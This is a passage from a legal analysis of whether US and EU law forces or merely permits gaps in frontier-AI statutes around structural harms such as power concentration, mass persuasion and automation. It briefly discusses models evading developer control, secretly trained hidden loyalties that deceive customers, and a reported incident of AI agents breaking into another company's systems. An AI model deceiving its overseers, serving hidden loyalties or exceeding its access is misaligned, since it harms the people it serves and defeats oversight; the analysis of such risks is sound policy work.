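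Once an economic rule exists, the Court can use it to protect democratic life. In February 2026 it ruled against Hungary for forcing the independent station Klubrádió off its FM frequency. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU Court Rebukes Hungary Over Radio License Cancellation* (2026), the authorities acted on disproportionate and discriminatory grounds, breaching both EU telecommunications rules and freedom of expression.

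Without such a rule, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights often does not apply to a member state. When Orbán sued several Hungarian news outlets over their reports about the supermarket chain Spar, the Court answered that the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, according to mfor.hu's *Megszületett az uniós döntés Orbán Viktorról és a magyar médiáról*. The Media Freedom Act could not help the outlets because they had published the reports before it applied.

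Article 2 TEU, which lists democracy and human rights among the EU's values, has recently become more useful in court. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found for the first time that a country had committed a separate breach of this article, by restricting children's access to content about homosexuality and gender reassignment, according to its *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026). *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), published by the Swedish research institute Sieps, notes that only structural rules causing serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights meet the Court's threshold, and that the EU must still stay within its powers when defending its values.

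A government that used AI to harass opposition voters on a large scale might therefore breach Article 2, and the Commission could sue it. But the ruling does not let the EU pass a law against an AI company merely because the company has become too powerful for a healthy democracy.

### Work and pay

Article 114 TFEU does not cover the rights and interests of employees, so a law that gives workers rights against automation usually has to rest on Article 153. That article lets the EU set minimum requirements on matters such as working conditions, but Article 153(5) excludes pay, the right of association, strikes and lockouts from this power.

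Denmark tested the exclusion of pay by challenging the 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages. It has no statutory minimum wage, and unions and employers negotiate wage floors for about 84 percent of its workers. *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of Social Constitutionalism* explains that Denmark objected less to any immediate duty than to EU supervision of wage-setting, which Denmark had always left to unions and employers. An Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, recommended annulling the whole directive.

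In November 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled only two provisions of the minimum wage directive. One listed criteria, such as purchasing power and productivity, that countries with a statutory minimum wage had to consider when setting it. The other was a rule that stopped automatic adjustments from lowering the minimum wage. The Court's press release, *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), explains that Article 153(5) bars only direct interference in pay, not every measure that affects wages, because otherwise the EU's power over working conditions would lose its substance.

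The duties to report on minimum wages and promote collective bargaining survived. A country where collective agreements cover less than 80 percent of workers must still draw up an action plan. Hurst concludes in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* that the EU keeps a "soft grasp" on minimum wages. *The Pay Exclusion* is more critical. It suggests that the directive could survive only by imposing no obligation on member states, but this overlooks the required reports and action plans.

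The judgment helps to show what the EU could do if AI reduced workers' share of national income. A directive requiring each country to keep wages above 55 percent of national income would very probably interfere directly in pay. A directive requiring countries to measure the share every year, and to publish a plan if it fell below 55 percent, would have a much better chance of being lawful. People could then see the loss of economic influence, but the EU could not order governments to reverse it through wages.

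### National security

Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. This exempts some of the settings where concentrated power would be most dangerous, such as an intelligence service that replaces its analysts with obedient AI systems.

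But a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that EU privacy rules applied when France made phone and internet companies keep customers' data for its security services. It distinguished these duties on companies from surveillance that a state carries out itself. The EU may therefore have some power over developers that supply a security service, but very little over how the service uses a model on its own computers. The exclusion would not normally apply to a tax authority or benefits office, since neither is a security service.

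### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the closest thing in EU law to the persuasion clause. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all its elements are present. The table applies them to the landlords' association that pays for a chatbot to argue against rent control.

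| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The rent-control chatbot |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably not, if it openly makes its case; possibly, if somebody designed it to invent facts |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to show if people read arguments and change their minds |
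| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Likely for some voters, but hard to prove for any one of them |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group | Very doubtful |

The condition of significant harm is the main obstacle to covering structural harms. The recitals mention health and financial interests in particular. A tenant whose rent rises after the measure fails has lost money, but only because most voters rejected the measure, and a court is unlikely to treat the result of a vote as a harm that the chatbot caused. The loss of fair political competition harms everybody, but it seems even less like the injuries that the recitals describe.

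The words "group of persons" could still help with diffuse harms. If the faulty tax chatbot had deliberately deceived its users, each would still have lost only a little, and the Act does not settle whether small losses can add up to significant harm. There is a reasonable case that they can, since the word "group" would otherwise add little.

The final text is broader than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. Article 114 did not require legislators to keep any harm condition, though such a condition makes the ban easier to defend as proportionate.

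The Act regulates other political persuasion. AI systems meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote are classified as high-risk, except for campaign tools whose output voters do not see directly. The rent-control chatbot would probably fall into this class. Its provider will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, keep records and allow for human oversight, but may still sell the chatbot. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious.

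### How the Charter limits restrictions on speech

Article 11 of the Charter protects freedom of expression and information. A European court applies the same test, in Article 52(1), to every restriction, whereas an American court first decides whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies. The law must be clear, leave the essence of the right intact and serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. It must also be suitable and necessary for that aim, and its burden must not be out of proportion to its benefit. Courts look more closely at restrictions on political speech, but such restrictions are not almost certain to fail.

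European law also accepts the aim of keeping wealthy groups from dominating public debate, which the US Supreme Court has rejected. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio for this reason. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), a charity that wanted to broadcast a television advertisement about the treatment of primates challenged the ban, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld it by nine votes to eight. That court is not part of the EU, but its judgments also matter to the EU's Court of Justice, because rights that appear in both the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights have the same meaning.

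The EU could therefore argue openly that persuasive models give too much influence to whoever can afford the best ones. The persuasion clause would still be at risk because it bans a whole type of product, whereas the British ban covered only broadcasting and left the charity free to use newspapers, leaflets and the internet. The judges in *Animal Defenders* also gave weight to the British Parliament's long and careful study of alternatives, so the EU legislature would need to do similar work.

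A law with a valid legal basis can still be struck down for violating the Charter. In 2006 an EU directive required phone and internet companies to store data on all their customers' communications. The Court of Justice rejected a challenge to the directive's internal market legal basis in 2009. Five years later, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it struck down the directive because the interference with privacy went beyond what was strictly necessary.

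### Legal certainty

The EU's counterpart to the vagueness doctrine is the principle of legal certainty. EU rules must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee their effects, especially when a rule can lead to penalties. The Charter separately requires the law to define crimes. As in the United States, courts expect more from businesses than from ordinary people, and a company may need legal advice to find out what a rule requires.

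In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that made countries punish pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive did not define. The Court upheld it because the legal systems of all the member states used the concept, which meant an obvious breach of a duty of care. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly when it accepted the Sherman Act's reliance on existing common law.

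The general-duty clause has no such background. In EU competition law, a "concentration" is a merger or an acquisition of control, which is much narrower than the concentration of power the clause covers. The drafter would also need an equivalent of "disempowerment" in all 24 official languages, because every language version is equally authoritative.

EU law tolerates more open wording than the Ninth Circuit did in the California Design Code case. The AI Act makes developers assess systemic risks to "the society as a whole" and leaves much of the detail to guidance and a code of practice. A duty to assess a broadly defined risk is easier to comply with than a ban on causing it, since a developer can show it did the assessment. But if the EU fined a developer for "disempowering humans", the developer would have a strong argument that it could not have foreseen the penalty.

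### Testing the five clauses

The *general-duty clause* has no adequate legal basis as written. It contains nothing about trade, and like the ban on tobacco advertising on café ashtrays, it would apply to conduct with no effect on the internal market. Article 352 would require unanimity and an objective other than promoting the EU's values. The narrower redraft, which limits one developer's share of insurance decisions, could rest on Article 114 if national limits differed or would soon differ.

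The *persuasion clause* could rest on the same article under the same condition, since the Court has upheld bans on products such as snus. It would still have to meet the Charter's test for restrictions on speech. Member states run their own national elections, so a country that wanted to ban persuasive chatbots from its campaigns might do better to pass its own law.

The EU already has a model for the *report clause*. Its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting, which rests partly on Article 114, requires large companies to report how their business affects people and the environment, including through their suppliers and customers. Lawmakers have since reduced the number of companies it covers. In the United States, the rules on compelled speech would be the main obstacle, but in the EU the main questions are whether the reports help investors and businesses across the market and whether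 the burden is proportionate. Part (b), the assessment of power, therefore has much better prospects in the EU than in California, although legislators would have to say which effects to assess. The EU could also collect the counts in part (a) under Article 338 TFEU, which gives it the power to produce statistics.

The *human-decision clause* needs more than one legal basis. Article 153 offers two for rules on dismissal. The EU can regulate working conditions by qualified majority, but it needs unanimity to regulate the protection of workers whose contracts end. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 relied on the power over working conditions and the EU's data-protection power in Article 16. It requires a human to make any decision to end a platform worker's contract or account, and it gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. A similar rule for all employees looks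 possible, though a government that opposed it could argue that the rule concerned dismissal rather than working conditions and so needed unanimity.

Article 16 would also support much of the clause's rule on benefits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that the law authorises. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That ruling goes further than the sample clause, which an employer or agency might satisfy by having somebody approve the system's output. An EU directive already restricts solely automated decisions in prosecutions unless the law authorises them with safeguards. A complete ban would probably need support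 from Article 82 TFEU, which covers criminal procedure but allows only minimum rules that help countries cooperate.

Part (a) of the *control clause*, on hidden loyalties, fits the EU's existing powers well. The EU already coordinates how public bodies buy goods and services, because governments might otherwise favour domestic suppliers. Companies would hesitate to bid abroad if each country had its own test for hidden loyalties, so a common test would help trade. The rule could not cover a model that an intelligence service builds and runs itself.

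It is harder to find a legal basis for part (b), the cap on computing capacity. EU competition law punishes a dominant company for abusing its position, but not for being large. The Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede competition, but it has to assess each merger's effects, whereas the cap would apply automatically. The EU has used its power to regulate the internal market to make far-reaching rules on company structure. In 2009 it made energy companies separate their electricity grids from their power stations, either by selling one or by running them independently. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 also allows the Commission to order a large platform to sell part of its business after repeated breaches. Those laws dealt with companies that could keep rivals out. A cap that applied even when competition was healthy would need evidence of conflicting national limits,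 and no member state appears to have such a limit. The merger regulation itself rests partly on Article 352, so a fixed limit on acquisitions might require unanimity too.

| Clause | Most plausible EU basis | Main difficulty | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-duty | None as written; Article 114 for a narrow version | No link to the market; legal certainty | Treaty change for a general duty |
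| Persuasion | Article 114 | Evidence of differing national rules; freedom of expression | National election law |
| Report | Article 114; Article 338 for statistics | Proportionality; defining the effects | Probably none needed |
| Human-decision | Articles 153 and 16, with Article 82 for prosecution | Possible unanimity for dismissals | National employment and criminal law |
| Control (a), hidden loyalties | Article 114 and the powers over public procurement | National security | National law for security services |
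| Control (b), computing cap | Article 114 or, with unanimity, Article 352 | No abuse or obstacle to trade | Competition law, case by case |

National law cannot fill every gap. The AI Act stops member states from restricting AI in areas it harmonises, with exceptions such as stronger protection for workers. National laws must also respect free movement within the EU. Agence Europe's *Hungarian legislation on protection of national sovereignty infringes EU law* reports that in February 2026 an Advocate General concluded that Hungary's 2023 law on protecting national sovereignty breached free movement and the Charter. A country that capped its developers' computing capacity or banned a type of chatbot would have to defend the restriction as necessary and proportionate.

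Giving the EU a general power over the distribution of political and economic influence would require changing the treaties. Under the ordinary procedure, all 27 governments must agree on the new text and every country must then ratify it, sometimes after a referendum. The last major revision, the Lisbon Treaty, took effect in 2009 after Irish voters had rejected it once. Governments that would accept stricter rules on AI companies might still oppose such a power, because a power to protect people's influence over the state could also let the EU supervise how national governments treat their own citizens.

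## Judging each gap: forced by law or chosen by drafters

Several of the redrafted clauses would probably survive a court challenge. A state could make insurers count their automated decisions, ban hidden loyalties in the software its agencies buy, and require a person to review decisions on benefits. None of the frontier statutes contains any of these rules, so the legal obstacles can't fully explain what the statutes leave out.

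### How to reach a verdict

The first step in judging a gap is to name the harm that the statutes omit and find the strongest clause that could cover it, even if that clause is not one of the five samples. The second step is to apply the legal limits to that clause. The third is to search the drafting record (earlier bills, amendments, veto messages and official reports) for the reason the drafters left it out.

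The legislative record can show only whether drafters gave a legal reason for a gap. It can't change the verdict on whether the law forced that gap, because a clause is lawful or unlawful whatever its drafters believed. Silence in the record proves very little. Lawyers who work for legislatures usually advise members in confidence, so someone may have raised a legal objection that the record omits. Silence doesn't show indifference either, since a sponsor who worries about concentrated power may be saving the subject for another bill.

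Dates help show which rulings drafters could have taken into account. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, more than a year before the Ninth Circuit blocked much of California's climate reporting requirements, so the bill's drafters can't have relied on that ruling. They could have known about the court's 2024 decision against required reports on hate speech and disinformation.

### California's record

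Newsom (2024) objected in his three-page *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the earlier bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models turned out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention free speech, vagueness or interstate commerce, and he even defended California acting alone if Congress does nothing.

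Newsom's complaint about context is relevant to structural harms, because a system that decides benefits claims matters for what it decides, however little it cost to train. Acting on that complaint might have led to something like the human-decision clause. But he treated threats to the democratic process and "disruptions in the workforce" as matters for separate laws, listing them among the subjects of other bills the legislature had sent him that year.

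After the veto he commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The study took its risk categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that separates malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which include labour market disruption and market concentration. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes SB 53 as drawing extensively on the working group's recommendations. Yet the findings at the start of SB 53 mention only catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The statute leaves out the systemic category, and the findings give no reason for the omission.

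The political fight in those years was about other issues. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and notes that they dropped its developer liability. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 also left out the earlier bill's yearly outside audits, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators cutting a bill down to get a governor's signature have little reason to add a new subject.

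SB 53 contains one measure against concentration, though it doesn't use the word. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to the hardware AI researchers need. The measure would add a public supplier without limiting any private one, and it depends on state funding.

### How one definition spread

New York's legislature originally chose a looser definition. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm didn't have to come from a single incident. The act also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The 2026 amendment removed that ban and substituted California's definition, including its single-incident requirement.

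The faulty tax chatbot's $1.2 billion in scattered losses would have met the original Act's requirements on the amount and kind of damage, with no dispute over whether thirty million conversations were one incident. The claim would still have failed, because bad tax advice was not one of the causes of critical harm listed in the Act. But the original wording was one step closer to covering diffuse harms than the later wording.

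The GW Regulatory Studies Center calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "an intentionally coordinated set" with shared scope and definitions. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have been considering similar bills. The omission of structural harms across these states may therefore reflect one decision in California that other legislatures copied.

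They also had a modest legal reason to copy, since matching definitions help states answer the charge that their AI laws conflict.

### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged but adds help with cyber weapons to the ways a model can cause the harm. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every few years, but not change the definition of risk.

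The bill's narrow scope does not seem to come from a fear of vague language, since the outside organisations that assess the largest developers would have to judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could easily disagree about the benefits of a model that cures a disease and also eliminates a profession. This judgment is at least as open-ended as many that a law on structural harms would require.

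In his office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models and gives developers "clear rules of the road". He doesn't explain why it omits other harms.

The organisation of Congress may explain why the FRONTIER Act's definition of risk leaves out labour markets and monopoly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors' earlier draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered subjects from cybersecurity to workforce programmes. They split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. With a broader definition of risk, other committees could have claimed a share of the bill, and Obernolte already called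 the process "frustratingly slow".

Industry has proposed the same boundary. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

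### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that does name structural harms. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A statement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), also lists civil liberties and labour protections among the programme's concerns, so the sponsors evidently meant to cover them.

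This wording would be unworkable as a prohibition. The bill doesn't specify how much erosion is significant or what makes a labour market healthy. A developer could argue that the word "and" requires all three kinds of erosion to happen together. "Incident" is also an odd word for a decline that may take twenty years.

The bill avoids most of these problems because no company's liability depends on the phrase. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must take part in the programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. It may not deploy the model otherwise, and a violation costs at least $1 million a day. A developer can comply without knowing what a healthy labour market is. The definition mainly sets what the department should test for.

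A drafter can therefore include a loosely defined harm in a statute if the definition guides an agency's research and the duties on companies remain precise. This also avoids much of the compelled-speech problem, because the developer supplies existing materials and the government writes the assessment. A developer could still object to handing over its model weights, which may be its most valuable trade secret.

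It is less clear that testing would work. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but it can't observe what happens to wages after a hundred thousand companies adopt the model. The bill partly allows for this by requiring a plan for permanent oversight as well as test results. The department would have to send Congress the plan within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would include an evaluation of whether AI systems could threaten competition or undermine civil liberties. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

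The senators' bill has not become law. It does show that drafters in both parties can name structural harms when they want to.

### How the EU's list became shorter

The European record is easier to follow because the independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice published successive drafts. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

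In the first draft (November 2024), the experts listed six systemic risks for signatories to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft (March 2025), they had moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider. The final Code of July 2025 requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation".

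The final Code still leaves some room for structural harms. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes, risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. But each developer analyses these risks for its own model and decides whether any of them qualifies, so a developer may well conclude that its own power is not a systemic risk.

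The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on "the society as a whole", so the Act didn't force the experts to make these risks optional. It may have encouraged them to, though, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can also discriminate.

### Corporate power concentration

The strongest clause Congress could pass would limit acquisitions of computing capacity, much as banking law limits mergers, and require developers to report their largest customers. Free-speech and takings claims against such a clause look weak, so Congress has chosen to leave this gap.

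The dormant commerce clause makes it legally risky for a state to block a purchase of data centres outside its borders. The state could still limit one developer's share of decisions made within its borders and ask for facts about the developer's sales, so its gap is narrowed, as is the EU's. The EU can punish abuse of a dominant position and require reports on market power, but an automatic cap would need evidence of conflicting national limits or, on another legal basis, the agreement of every member state's government.

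The drafting record contains almost nothing on this subject apart from CalCompute. CNA describes Congress as heavily lobbied by large technology companies. Those companies would have more reason to oppose a limit on their size than almost any other clause. That suggests a motive for leaving such a limit out, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

### Seizure of power by someone who controls AI

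A violent coup can fall outside the definitions of catastrophe in all three states' statutes because the AI model used in it followed its user's orders. Suppose a general uses a frontier model to direct armed drones against a state capitol, and 300 people die. The attack causes more than 50 deaths in one incident, but the drones are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The general supervised the model throughout, so it did not act without human oversight, and it did not evade its user's control.

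The FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons would cover a plotter whose model wrote malware for an attack on the electricity grid, if the attack caused enough deaths or damage, but the addition would not cover the drones.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that comes closer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said in September that they would seek a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define to include systems capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The ban would also keep such systems from people plotting to seize power. But someone could take power with a much less capable system, and a developer would struggle to know in advance whether its model could "undermine" a government.

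Criminal law already forbids overthrowing the government by force, although prosecutors can use it only if the attempt fails. The best additional clause is the ban on secretly training a public body's model to serve someone else, combined with records of who gave the system its orders and access for an independent auditor. States could impose all of this on their own agencies and suppliers, and Congress could do the same for federal purchasing. Both have chosen the gap, except that the law forces states to leave federal agencies alone. The EU can regulate public purchasing but not a security service that builds its own model, so its gap is narrowed.

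Existing incident-reporting rules would miss many hidden loyalties. State laws and the FRONTIER Act cover a model that deceives *its developer* in a way that raises catastrophic risk. But if the developer's chief executive ordered the hidden loyalty, the model may have deceived only the customer.

### Loss of economic influence through automation

No legislature could enforce a general ban on economic disempowerment, because nobody could tell what it prohibited. Congress could let an agency limit automated decisions industry by industry, under a standard as definite as the earlier test of whether users could replace a developer within a year. Congress could also require employers to publish how many decisions they automate, and it has broad power to tax automated work and give the money to the public. Those payments would keep people out of poverty, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out,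 people can be well off and still have little say. Settled law gives Congress enough ways to act that this gap counts as chosen.

A state can use similar tools for decisions and jobs within its borders. Its gap is narrowed because it can do little about companies elsewhere that automate first and undercut local ones in a national market, and it probably can't make developers estimate how much work their customers have automated. The EU's gap is also narrowed. The treaties exclude direct interference in pay, but the EU could still require governments to measure labour's share of income and publish plans.

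Drafters have the best excuse for this gap. A definition of catastrophe requires a number, and people can agree that 50 deaths are too many, but they have no comparable agreement on how much of an economy humans should run themselves. A legislature can still pick a figure for one industry, as it does for speed limits, but that would be a political decision with little evidence to guide it.

### Mass persuasion

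Free-speech law prevents both Congress and the states from banning a model because it is good at changing political opinions with true statements. They can still ban several kinds of deception and stop their own agencies from campaigning. The law therefore forces only part of the American gap, but a worried legislator would care most about that part.

The record fits a legal explanation fairly well here. Newsom's veto message shows that the legislature had already taken up deepfakes and misinformation in other bills, and a federal judge later struck down the main election-deepfake law. After that, a sponsor who wanted to regulate persuasion had good reason to keep those rules separate from rules on weapons.

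European law is more open to such a ban. The EU recognizes that wealthy groups may gain too much influence over public debate, and the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. But the AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. No court has decided whether a ban on openly persuasive models would respect freedom of expression, so it is unsettled whether EU law forces this gap.

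### Removal of people from state decisions

A legislature has its clearest authority over its own officials. It can require a person to decide benefits claims, examine evidence that an automated system did not use and give reasons, so the gap in benefits decisions is one that states have chosen. California regulates some government decisions, since its law on automated dismissals applies to public employers. Prosecutors' independence under some state constitutions may complicate similar rules for them, and the law forces states to leave federal decisions to Congress.

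Congress could impose the same rules on federal benefits and employment, so the gap there is a choice too. It is unsettled whether Congress could stop a president from relying on AI to select people for prosecution. EU data-protection law narrows the gap by restricting many fully automated decisions, but the EU has limited power over criminal procedure and almost none over how a security service makes its own decisions.

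The definitions in the state statutes and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exclusions matter most when a state uses force. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's report that Israel's military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The military disputed that account. If an American agency lawfully used such a tool, no number of resulting deaths would count towards catastrophic risk under the American definitions.

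### The verdicts

The verdicts assume that legislators use the strongest clause available to them.

| Gap | US states | Congress | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate power concentration | Narrowed: in-state limits and sales reports, but no national cap on computing | Chosen | Narrowed: reports and action against abuse, but no automatic cap without more evidence or unanimity |
| Seizure of power by someone who controls AI | Chosen for state bodies; forced for federal ones | Chosen | Narrowed: purchasing rules, but not for security services' own systems |
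| Loss of economic influence through automation | Narrowed: in-state decisions and jobs only | Chosen | Narrowed: measurement and plans, but no direct control of pay |
| Mass persuasion | Narrowed: mainly deception and the state's own campaigning | Narrowed: the same | Unsettled |
| Removal of people from state decisions | Chosen for benefits; forced for federal decisions | Chosen for benefits and employment; unsettled for prosecution | Narrowed: limited power over prosecution and almost none over security services |

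A gap can count as "chosen" even if drafters never considered it. Drafters who never thought about hidden loyalties left the same gap as those who considered them and decided to wait.

### The case for leaving these harms out

The drafters have a respectable defence. Newsom wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and nobody has yet measured a loss of human influence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with disclosure duties, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. A 30 percent cap on the share of insurance decisions made with one developer's models could make little sense two years later if insurers had begun to combine models from several developers in every decision.

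According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, developers must already file quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and the exercise could become a formality. Long essays on the distribution of power would probably become a formality sooner.

Drafters also have to win votes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that the incoming Congress wants heavier regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto its bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation. Almost every legislator opposes engineered plagues, but automation that puts a clerk out of work may save her employer's customers money. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo's view that large developers and safety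 advocates both already support disclosure and outside audits. A sponsor could lose that support by adding a cap on the developers' size.

The litigation risk is also real, at least for a drafter who wants to widen the existing definition, because a successful challenge could invalidate the duties on weapons and cyberattacks as well.

The best argument is that other laws suit these harms better. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as regulating frontier models, and that model developers can't do it alone. An insurance regulator understands claims better than an AI office would. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, observe that each state AI bill in 2025 typically dealt with one or two kinds of harm. California's separate law on dismissals shows that this approach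 can work.

### Where the defence falls short

Critics reply that a focus on rogue AI benefits the people who own AI that obeys them. The Nation argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its masters want. The general's coup shows that this criticism fits the statutes closely, but a legislature can worry about both kinds of danger. The criticism doesn't mean that fears of rogue AI are invented. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

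Thin evidence is a good reason to collect more before banning something. When California passed SB 53, the disasters it covers were also only forecasts, and the legislature responded by requiring reports. It could respond to uncertainty about automation the same way, provided it asked companies for facts about their own business. Counts of the decisions insurers make without human review would cost little to collect and would show within a few years whether the fear is exaggerated.

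The political obstacle is also uneven. Hawley and Blumenthal, who come from opposite parties, named three structural harms in one line. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that in October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed both federal standards against catastrophe and human oversight of decisions on employment, health care and credit. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it again in January. A framework is much easier to publish than to pass, but combining the two kinds of protection is evidently politically conceivable.

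The argument that other laws already cover a harm works only where such laws exist, and some structural harms aren't covered by any. Suppose one developer's models make 20 percent of the important decisions in each of ten industries. Each industry's regulator would see that 80 percent of its market was still open to rivals. Nobody would be responsible for noticing that the developer could disrupt all ten industries by changing one model. Antitrust officials might notice, but they would have no violation to pursue if the developer had won its customers fairly.

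None of the four defences explains why the frontier statutes permit hidden loyalties in software that the state buys. A legislature doesn't need studies to know that a permit system shouldn't secretly favour one property developer. Banning such loyalties would cost honest suppliers almost nothing and raise hardly any constitutional difficulty, and no industry regulator is already responsible for preventing them. The ban would be hard to enforce against a well-concealed loyalty, but a supplier that hid one after promising in its contract that there was none would be taking a serious risk.
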